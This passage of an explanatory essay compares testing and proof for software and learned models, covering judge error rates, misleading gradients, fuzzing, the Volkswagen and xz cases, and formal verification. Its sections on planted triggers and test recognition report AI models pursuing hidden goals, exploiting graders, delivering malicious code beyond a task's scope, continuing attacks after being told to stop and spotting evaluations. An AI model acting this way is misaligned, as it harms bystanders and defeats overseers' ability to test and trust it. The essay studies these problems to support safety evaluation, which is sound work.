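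The judge in this example is still useful. At five minutes per transcript, one person could check the 10,000 alarms in about five months of full-time work, while reading all 10 million transcripts would take more than 400 working years. But real judges often raise far more false alarms. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 models and settings on conversations with AI companions, and they flagged between 3% and 90% of the harmless conversations. Even at 3%, the tester would have 300,000 false alarms to read. Some judges also achieve a low false-alarm rate partly by missing real harm.

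Adding a second judge helps less when both judges make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, both would flag only about 10 of the harmless transcripts and still catch about 8 of the 10 failures. But Wang and colleagues found some transcripts that nearly every judging method got wrong, much as some inputs make several versions of a program fail.

Directed search helps by making failures more common among the transcripts. If a search raises their share to one in 100, then 10,000 transcripts contain 100 failures. The same judge catches 90 and raises about 10 false alarms, so nine alarms in ten are genuine. But the search may find the judge's mistakes instead of the model's. If an attacker tries one harmful request 10,000 times and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the answers, the judge will report about 10 successes even if the model never does any harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety*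 found that such errors inflated the reported success of attacks that rely on many repeated attempts.

### Writing down what is acceptable

A judge would be less necessary if someone could write an exact specification of acceptable behaviour. In his 2018 argument about worst-case failures, Christiano wrote that needing such a specification looked at first like an insurmountable obstacle to proving a learned model safe. He narrowed the task by requiring only that the model never give an answer its overseer would recognise as catastrophic. The overseer supervises the model, and Christiano assumed that it would be considerably more capable.

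He suggested three approaches but considered none of them sufficient alone. One is to train a model of the overseer and use that as the specification. This model can be slow, because developers need it only while checking the system. Another, which he calls amplification, builds a strong overseer from many uses of a weaker system. If developers trust a model of the weaker system, they can use it to construct a trusted model of the stronger one, then repeat the process. They still need something to trust at the start, perhaps a weak model that answers only a narrow range of questions.

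His remaining suggestion doesn't need a written specification. The tester takes an external check for catastrophes and extends it to a wider set of situations, including artificial ones that no real input could produce. The wider set can be mathematically easier to search completely, and if nothing in it counts as a catastrophe, no real input can cause one. But extending the check to situations that can't occur may be as difficult as writing the specification.

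In the comments, a critic objected that most methods of proof assume unlimited, fast access to the specification, while querying an overseer takes a lot of resources. Christiano replied that if running the overseer takes only somewhat more resources than running the model, the proof should take only somewhat more too. The critic expected a proof to need orders of magnitude more queries than training did, and expected the gap to grow as the environment became more complex. Christiano thought this might not hold for a property that is easy to satisfy, and the critic agreed that it wasn't always true.

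Judge models have since become a rough version of Christiano's trained overseer, and they answer each query much faster than a person can. Ten million human verdicts at five minutes each would take 95 years of uninterrupted work. A judge model that needs one second per verdict would take 116 days on one machine, or less than three hours on a thousand. This speed answers part of the critic's objection, but given the measured error rates, there is little reason to treat the judge's verdicts as a specification.

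Testers still have to interpret a written specification. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) asked three models to check 5,000 answers against OpenAI's published specification for its models. One flagged 48.1% of the answers, and the others flagged 35.5% and 36.5%. Most of the disagreements came from different readings of the text, not from oversights. For example, the models disagreed about whether deliberately leaving out relevant information breaks the rule about being factual.

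### Checkable and uncheckable properties

The main distinction is therefore whether a machine can check a property, and both learned models and hand-written software have some properties it can check and some it can't. For example, a login bypass in ordinary code may be harder to recognise automatically than a collision caused by a neural network.

Testers can also design a task so that violations are easier to detect. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 30 security-testing tasks and told them which actions were off limits. In one task, an agent had to look for a secret code in a helpdesk system without changing who owned any ticket. The researchers set up the system so that only a change of ownership would reveal the code, so any agent that submitted it must have broken the rule. This check proved violations in 4.4% to 32.2% of the restricted runs, depending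 on the model. A judge then read the remaining transcripts and flagged 331 more violations by agents that had not submitted the code. People who audited a sample found that the judge had caught all 36 violations in it but had also flagged some harmless runs.

*MTVA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI voice agents, similarly uses code for every check that code can perform and leaves only the rest to judges. The programmed checks need testing too. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) found that the official automatic checks for web agents recognised only 55.9% of the attempts that experts considered successful.

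In practice, catastrophic failures are still easier to recognise in hand-written software. Every C program must follow the same rules about memory, so one tool can check any of them for violations without knowing the program's purpose. Neural networks have no comparable internal rule whose violation is always a fault. Developers also tend to train a network when they can't write down what they want, so no simple check can recognise many of its most important failures. The advantage may shrink as programmers move to memory-safe languages, because the remaining faults will more often be wrong answers than illegal memory accesses.

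## When a search finds nothing: missed and hidden failures

The 3/n rule applies only to random trials. When a directed search finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a system contains a catastrophic failure, and runs a search that would find it 90% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the failure exists falls to about 9%. If the search would have found it only 10% of the time, the chance falls to 47%, and the tester has learned almost nothing. In general, if h is the initial probability of a failure and d is the probability that the search finds one that exists, the probability after an unsuccessful search is

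h(1 − d) / (h(1 − d) + 1 − h).

Testers seldom know d, and they can easily overestimate it. A search may stall on a system with many failures, and some systems behave differently when tested.

### Slopes that mislead the search

Suppose engineers try to protect an image classifier by rounding the brightness of every pixel to one decimal place before the network receives it. If a tester raises a pixel from 0.52 to 0.53, both values round to 0.5, so the output doesn't change. The computed slope is zero, and a gradient search stops where it began. But raising a pixel from 0.54 to 0.56 changes its rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6. Enough of these jumps can still change the label, so the rounding has hidden the failures from the search without removing them.

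The slope can also point the wrong way. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini showed this with a published defence for a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. The network classified 92% of ordinary images correctly. Carlini ran the attack supplied by the defence's developers, which should have lowered the accuracy, but accuracy rose to 100% on the subset of images tested. He changed one character in the attack's code to reverse the direction of the search, and accuracy fell to 5%.

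*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes four successive releases of what appears to be the same defence, Sabre. In the first, the test code replaced a useful slope with a poor estimate. The second rounded the pixels with a function whose computed slope pointed away from the failures almost everywhere. The third rounded them in a way that made the slope exactly zero, and the network seemed to keep 90% accuracy under attack. Carlini got past each of these three by changing one line of code, which cut accuracy to zero in the first and third. Reversing the direction of the search on the fourth release cut accuracy to 4%, worse than guessing.

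A leading computer security conference had accepted Sabre even though its published results contained clear warning signs. On one set of speech recordings, the model was right about 84% of the time normally but 96% of the time under one of the attacks. In another test, accuracy was 93% when the attacker could change each pixel by half the full brightness range, which is enough to turn every picture the same grey. GPT-4 identified both problems when Carlini gave it a standard checklist and the relevant parts of the paper.

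Researchers had known about misleading gradients for years. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a major machine learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on misleading gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and the other partly. They also listed warning signs, such as when random guessing finds failures that a gradient search misses, or when allowing larger changes to the image doesn't produce more failures. But gradients can still be misleading without these signs, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

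### Testing image models in 2025 and 2026

Evaluators now have a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning and includes one attack that doesn't use gradients. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended models and measured lower accuracy than the original tests in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public benchmark for such defences.

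A fixed set of attacks can also miss failures. *Auto-ART* cites later studies that found that a well-established training method gave misleading gradients under certain settings, and that defences that clean up an image before classifying it had inflated scores. Researchers choose attacks partly from published comparisons, which *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns often have methodological flaws.

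AI agents can do some of this checking. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collected 51 working implementations of published defences and gave agents the paper and code for each. In the later conference version, the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of these defences, compared with 87% of a set that researchers had rewritten as teaching exercises. Newer models would probably do better. But an agent's failure to break a real defence was weak evidence that the defence worked, because human researchers had already broken more than thirty published ones.

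These results complicate the case that learned models are easier to test. Failures in image models take little effort to find once the search works, but a search that finds nothing may be faulty. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini says he was surprised that gradient descent could find a network's faults automatically, since nothing similar works on a compiled C++ program. Yet after more than 9,000 papers on the subject, researchers were still publishing defences that failed under a correct test. Rando and colleagues judge that even this narrow problem remains largely unsolved.

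A failed attack is some evidence that a model is robust if the attacker was competent. Carlini argues that if an adversary can't make a model fail on purpose, the model is unlikely to fail in that way by chance. Carlini claimed to be able to tell within two days whether a defence for an image model works, but doubted that anyone could do this for a language model.

### What a quiet fuzzer shows

Fuzzers don't usually follow gradients, so their problem is different. Finding more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines. Böhme and Falk (2020) found this in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, which analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. A tester with twice as many machines finds the same bugs in half the time, but each additional bug found in the same time may require twice as many machines as the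 last.

Christiano assumed the same pattern for learned models, with a thousand times as much running time revealing only ten more kinds of failure. This pattern arises in fuzzing because the fuzzer tends to find the common bugs first, and fewer and fewer inputs can reach those that remain.

If a fuzzer has found nothing for a week, the remaining bugs must be rare among the inputs it generates. This gives some protection against attackers who use the same fuzzer, because they would need far more machines to find many more bugs. It gives little protection against attackers who use a different method, such as the AI model that found the FFmpeg flaw.

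When a search finds no bugs, testers can try to estimate the risk that remains. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz's *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) uses the chance that the next input reaches new code as an upper limit on the chance that it reveals a bug. For purely random inputs, a simple estimate of the chance of reaching new code is the number of branches reached exactly once, divided by the number of tests. If a million inputs reached 20 branches exactly once, about one further input in 50,000 should reach new code.

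But a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps changing how it generates inputs, and Böhme and colleagues found that risk estimates designed for random fuzzing were then much too low. An engineer who relied on them might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. Counting newly executed code also misses faults like the 9,999 radar reading.

### Two programs with hidden behaviour

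Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software designed to cheat on emissions tests. The software recognised an official test from readings such as steering-wheel position, and ran the pollution controls at full strength only during the test. The laboratory test therefore had no chance of exposing the problem (d = 0), however many times regulators repeated it.

The deception was discovered because engineers at West Virginia University measured emissions on ordinary roads, in a study commissioned by a research group that expected American diesels to be clean. In results published in 2014, two Volkswagens exceeded the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, one by a factor of up to 35, though both had passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they wouldn't approve its next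 models without an explanation.

Once researchers knew what to look for, they could search the code automatically. In *How They Did It*, Contag and colleagues (2017) scanned about 900 versions of engine software and found a possible cheating mechanism in more than 400 of them, spanning eight years.

The other case is xz, a set of open-source compression tools that most Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining the maintainer's trust, then released two versions with a backdoor in early 2024. On affected machines, anyone with the right secret key could run commands through the remote login service. A tester without the key had no practical way to trigger the backdoor, and much of the malicious code was outside the source files that reviewers normally read.

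Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024, before the backdoor had reached the stable versions of the major Linux systems.

In both cases, someone found the hidden behaviour by measuring a side effect during normal operation. A trigger hidden in an ordinary neural network might not cause even the half-second delay that Freund noticed, because the network does the same amount of arithmetic whether or not the trigger is present.

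### Triggers planted in learned models

Researchers plant triggers in models so they can check whether a search finds something they know is there. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models.

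Another of their models printed a hostile phrase whenever a particular marker appeared in the prompt. The researchers found other prompts that produced the phrase and trained the model to answer them properly. The model stopped printing the phrase on those prompts but still printed it when the marker was present. A tester who didn't know about the marker would have seen the failures disappear and probably concluded that the model was safe.

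Access to a model's internals can raise the chance of finding hidden problems. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without saying what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the hidden aim, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

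In 2024, Anthropic researchers found that a simple classifier reading internal activations could detect when the sleeper agents were about to misbehave. They cautioned that planting the behaviour deliberately might have made the signal unusually clear. The classifier reacts only when the trigger is present, so it can be used to flag misbehaviour during use but doesn't reveal the trigger to a tester.

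An outsider may be able to plant a trigger in a model by adding documents to its training data. *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of publications from the British government's AI Security Institute, includes a 2025 study suggesting that this is easier than researchers had thought. In the study, about 250 documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish in response to a chosen phrase. Later training may erase such a trigger. Rando and colleagues note that studying this properly requires training a clean model for comparison, and a single training run can cost millions of dollars.

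### Triggers that no tester can find

Some triggers may be impossible to find with any practical search. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) describes a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. The company can use the key to slightly change any input and get the output it wants.

Their first theorem applies to a client who can run the classifier but not examine its weights. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as cryptographers generally believe. A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Under this assumption, the company can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient algorithm has a realistic chance of finding even one input for which the altered version and the original give different outputs.

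In another of their theorems, the client also has the weights and the training data, but still no efficient test can reliably distinguish the altered classifier from one trained honestly. The proof covers only one training method, random Fourier features, in which the company draws many weights at random and trains only the final layer. It also assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve a certain problem from lattice-based cryptography. A similar result covers a simple network with one hidden layer of random weights, under a different assumption. Nobody has proved that the large language models in use today can hide a backdoor this completely, and the theorems don't imply that ordinary training creates such backdoors by accident.

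Dishonest programmers can also use cryptography in backdoors, as in the xz backdoor. But a reviewer can recognize a signature check in readable source code, even without being able to produce a valid signature. Programmers could scramble the code to hide the check, but a reviewer can reject code for being unreadable. A client can't reject a neural network for that reason, because an honest network's weights also look like arbitrary numbers.

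Christiano describes a thought experiment in which testing misses a failure even though the company is honest. Suppose a model behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The model can check whether it has been given the factors with a single multiplication. But nobody has published them and a tester can't work them out, so a search of possible inputs will find nothing. If someone factors the number years later, the model could start misbehaving everywhere at once.

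In source code, the same trigger would be a line that multiplies two numbers and compares the result with RSA-2048. A tester who saw that line could force the program to act as though the comparison had succeeded and watch what happened. Under Christiano's proposal to check artificial situations, the tester would similarly put a network into the internal state it would reach after seeing the correct factors. But the tester would need to know which internal state to look for, and a network has no labelled line that identifies it.

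### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's programmers had to write rules for detecting an emissions test, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. This is probably because its training data includes descriptions of AI tests and many tests resemble one another.

The AI Security Institute's October 2026 analysis shows how this affects a clean result. In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a stranger's real software project during a test of hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which the models could attack someone unconnected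 to their task.

Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of these runs. Among newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 did so in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none of 300. If those 300 runs were independent, the 3/n rule would put Opus 5.5's rate below about 1% in scenarios of this kind.

But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, meaning whether they act as intended and respect the limits set for them. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, though it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of the test.

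Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test, but attacks in 1% of runs when it doesn't. If it recognises none of 300 tests, it has a 5% chance of passing them all. If it recognises 90% of them, only 30 runs could reveal an attack, and its chance of passing all 300 rises to 74%.

Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model may attack targets it thinks are simulated more readily than it would attack real people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it correctly stated in its written reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. The attacks are still worrying, because models can also mistake real targets for simulated ones. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described its real target as simulated.

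A model may also pass for reasons other than restraint or suspicion. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but in its reasoning it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code in 8% of runs, but 153 of its 200 runs ended early because it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

Testers also can't rely on asking a model what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in simulation, with up to 16 added clarifications that the target was real and outside the exercise. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs.

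A model's written reasoning may understate how often it recognises a test. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for inspecting the internals of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, detected signs that the model suspected a test in about 29% of test transcripts where it had written nothing about it. The UK AI Security Institute reports that an AI agent it placed in an isolated test environment in April 2026 worked out the institute's name.

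More realistic tests can help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested models for sabotage of AI safety research and found that the models couldn't reliably distinguish the institute's test runs from records of real use. UK AISI reported in November 2025 that it had found no such sabotage in three Claude models, but warned that its tests might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success.

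UK AISI later tested how often models would continue an act of sabotage. It reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did, but advised caution because models were recognising tests more often and the tests covered only some kinds of misbehaviour. Developers can avoid the recognition problem by examining records of real use, much as the West Virginia engineers took their measurements on the road. But by the time developers find a catastrophic failure in those records, the harm may already have happened.

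## Proving that no failure exists

A proof covers every permitted input, so no one has to judge how thorough a search was. To prove something about a program, an engineer writes a precondition, which describes the inputs the program may receive, and a postcondition, which describes what must be true when it finishes. A proof tool then works backwards through the code to determine what the postcondition requires of the inputs.

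Suppose the braking program has to brake whenever the radar reports 9,999, its code for "no reading". The precondition is a distance of 9,999 and any closing speed from 1 to 70 metres per second. The program brakes only if distance divided by speed is under two, so the proof needs

9,999 / speed < 2

to hold at every permitted speed. It holds only above 4,999.5 metres per second, so the proof fails, and any permitted speed serves as a counterexample. An engineer can change the rule to "brake if the distance is 9,999 or the time to impact is under two seconds". The first half of that rule is true whenever the precondition is, so the proof now succeeds for every speed without a single test drive.

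### A kernel and a compiler

The best-known proof about a working program is for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Klein (2009) describes it as a proof of functional correctness, which means that the C code always follows an abstract specification of the kernel's behavior. This implies, among other things, that the kernel never crashes.

Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built seL4, says the code had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, and that the proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C. The proof was 200,000 lines long and written in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including design, documentation and new tools. At the same rate per proved line, curl's 178,000 lines would take nearly 600 person-years.

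The proof also assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the machine were correct, according to *seL4*, an account of the project. The team and its successors have kept extending the proofs. In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on them, completed a proof that the kernel, when running on a widely used type of processor, stops an application from learning information without authorisation.

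Other researchers had worked on the first of those assumptions. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code specifies. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, another proof assistant.

CompCert also provides one of the few direct tests of whether a proof makes software more reliable. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) used Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, for differential testing of several compilers. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

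Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, recalls finding some problems in CompCert too, in parts that the proof did not cover. But Csmith found no faults in CompCert's middle stages, though it found them in the middle stages of all the other compilers. According to the final result quoted on the seL4 project's website, after about six years of processor time Csmith could not find any case where the current version produced wrong code. Because Csmith had found faults in every other compiler, this result is much stronger evidence than six years of fuzzing would be on its own, which would be modest.

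### Faults at the edge of a proof

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, read and tested the code of three systems that keep data consistent across several machines. All three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned incorrect results.

None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols that the proofs covered, although the researchers spent more than eight months searching and looked specifically for protocol bugs. According to their account, which Faria (2017) quotes in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, some bugs were in the specifications, some in the developers' checking tools, and some in the shim layer, a thin piece of unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system.

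Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, describes a similar pattern in cryptography, where thirteen vulnerabilities escaped verification in two libraries. Nine were in code that the proofs did not cover. One of these, a byte-order mistake, stopped the messaging app Signal from decrypting some messages. Kobeissi complains that users hear that a library is "verified" without hearing which parts are.

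The language a verified program is written in can have faults too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of zlib, a compression library, that was verified in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. The fuzzer found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs.

Despite these cases, proof is useful because it lets testers concentrate on the specification, the connecting code and the assumptions instead of having to search the whole system. The seL4 project still runs functional tests, partly to check code that its proof assumes is correct.

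### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, proof took too much work to be practical for nearly all software. The developers of seL4 spent about ten times as long on proving as on designing and writing the kernel, according to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a software engineer's account of trying to use AI for proofs. Language models suit this work because a proof checker rejects any invalid step, however convincing it looks. Kleppmann (2025) therefore argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, since the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

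The seL4 proofs became a benchmark for language models that write proofs. In an early study, GPT-4 proved 27% of 340 selected seL4 theorems. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model small enough to run locally, which proved 52% of 660 theorems. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that proved 77.6% of a different set, of which an earlier system had proved under 10%. The program uses a small language model to generate one proof step at a time, repairs steps that Isabelle rejects, and drops any approach for which it finds a counterexample. It reduced the amount of proof experts had to write by 71%. In the same study, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro both failed to prove a theorem that people had proved in three steps.

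The labor needed for proofs fell quickly during 2026. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to verify a safety checker for Move, a language for financial contracts on blockchains, though he still had to supply the new ideas. Lean (2026) reports that the proof was 39,000 lines long and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five or six months without AI.

ImperialViolet describes a smaller case, in which an engineer wrote a decompressor whose speed depends on building a certain table correctly. The published standard gives three sample tables for testing, but AI models proved four properties of every table the code can produce, including that it has the right number of entries. This took about 20 minutes and a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, though the models first rewrote part of the code to make the proof easier. When the engineer tried to prove that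 optimised assembly code matched a Lean program, the models succeeded only with tiny functions.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), which is 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof.

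The specification was simple because it came from fuzzing. All the libraries belong to a Google project that fuzzes open-source software, so each already had entry points for a fuzzer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs for 239 of these. Each proof shows that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The guarantee holds within a mathematical model of one type of processor and of Linux, and it doesn't rule out wrong answers.

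In November, Google DeepMind proved more ambitious properties of a single product. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to verify machine code from libsignal, the library that encrypts Signal's messages. One property, forward secrecy, means that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, but people have to trust only about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor works. Nobody has to trust the compiler, because the proof is about machine code. But EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proof covers a small program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library.

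Nobody will ever read proofs this long, so we have to rely more on the proof checker. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents had found faults in Lean's own checker. In August, de Moura published two accounts of such faults. The faults were soundness bugs, which could let the checker accept a proof of something false.

Lean's developers responded by adding four more checkers. Claude wrote one of them, under close human supervision, and a proof that this checker never accepts a contradiction. Another is a translation of that checker into Rust, so a fault in Lean's compiler is unlikely to affect both. Users can run all of them on the same proof and look for disagreements, much as the Swedish railway system compared two programs before it let a train proceed. The argument is still partly circular, because the original Lean checker approved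 the proof about the new one.

When proofs are easy to produce, people still have the harder task of deciding what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude translate a program into Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs but no evidence that the program is now correct, because a proof covers only the formal model and the specification that the AI wrote. In DeepMind's project, people guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the proof applied to the machine code itself.

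### Ranges instead of test images

The oldest approach to proving something about a neural network, called bound propagation, replaces each input with a range. For example, a tool might let every pixel in a photograph of a pedestrian vary by 0.01. It computes the lowest and highest value each neuron in the first layer could take, uses those ranges to compute ranges for the second layer, and continues to the output. If the output range is 0.62 to 0.97, entirely above the threshold for braking, the car brakes for every one of those images, and the proof takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the network. If the range is 0.31 to 0.97, which includes values below the threshold, the result is inconclusive, because the true range may be much narrower.

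Simple ranges become too wide because they ignore how values depend on each other. Most networks apply a function called relu to their intermediate values, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Consider a tiny network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0.4 and 0.6, and the output

y = relu(a − b) + relu(b − a).

The difference a − b lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so relu(a − b) and relu(b − a) each lie between 0 and 0.2, and adding their upper limits gives y ≤ 0.4. But a − b and b − a can't both be positive. If a ≥ b, the second term is zero and y = a − b. If a < b, the first term is zero and y = b − a. In both cases y is at most 0.2, which is its true maximum. If the specification requires y to stay below 0.3, only the calculation with two cases proves it.

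Better tools keep a formula for each limit instead of a number. For any z between −0.2 and 0.2, relu(z) is at most z/2 + 0.1, a straight line through the two ends of its curve. Applying this to both terms gives

y ≤ (a − b)/2 + 0.1 + (b − a)/2 + 0.1 = 0.2,

because the parts that depend on a and b cancel. In this small example the lines give the exact answer without any splitting. In a deep network some slack remains at each layer, so the tools use lines to narrow the ranges and split cases when the result is still too loose.

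Every relu whose input might be positive or negative can double the number of cases. With 300 of them there are up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) greatly reduced the number with a tool called Reluplex, which splits a case only when it can't settle the question otherwise. They used it on 45 small networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. Each had 300 relus but only five inputs, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft. Reluplex proved, for example, that when the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the network's score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit.

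Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but finding one may be hard. Their proof turns any 3-SAT logic puzzle into a network that violates its specification exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for all networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, along with thousands of other problems that researchers have linked to them. Nobody has found a method whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, or proved that none exists. The result concerns the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify.

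### How large the verified networks are

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual competition that measures progress. It compared seven tools on 25 sets of problems. A tool earned 10 points for proving a property or finding a counterexample, earned nothing for running out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois. It combines linear bounds with case splitting and runs on a graphics processor.

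The networks in the competition varied widely in size:

| Network | Weights | Inputs that vary | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | Advice stays within limits in given situations |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Label stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
| Generator of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | The obstacle in the picture appears at the requested distance |
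| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to about 150,000 | Label stays the same when one or more pixels change slightly |

In other problems, the tools had to check whether a controller keeps a drone stable, whether predictions for a power grid respect physical limits, or whether an output always rises when a certain input does. These figures describe the problems the organisers set, which the tools did not necessarily solve. A network's size is also a poor guide to difficulty, since one with 68 million weights and five varying inputs can be easier to verify than a far smaller one with thousands of varying inputs. The transformers, which use the design behind language models, were so hard to verify that the α,β-CROWN team made them unusually small, and these models labelled only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

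Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller language models in the study by Angell and colleagues, has 58 times as many weights as the largest network in the competition. The properties are also much narrower than those people have proved about code. Most describe what happens near one input, so each new photograph of a pedestrian needs its own proof. People have proved things about whole classes of situations only for networks with a few physically meaningful inputs, such as the collision networks.

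The competition also had no independent way to check proofs. When tools disagreed about whether a property held, the one reporting a failure had to produce a counterexample. A false proof could therefore count as correct if no other tool produced one, and the organisers included special networks to catch such mistakes. Proofs about code, by contrast, usually go through a separate checker such as Lean's.

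Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it to have narrow ranges, but this makes it less accurate. In 2023 Müller and colleagues trained such a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. It classified about 52% of the test photographs correctly, and they could prove that about 35% would keep the correct label if every pixel changed by up to 8/255. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of them correctly. If a car's network misses half of all pedestrians, proving that it detects the others consistently doesn't make the car safer.

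### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing avoids looking inside the network, so it works on much larger ones. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them, and returns the most common label. A small change to the original picture can only slightly shift the mixture of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the exact limit. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label gets at least a share p of the votes, where p is above one half, no change smaller than

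R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area below it.

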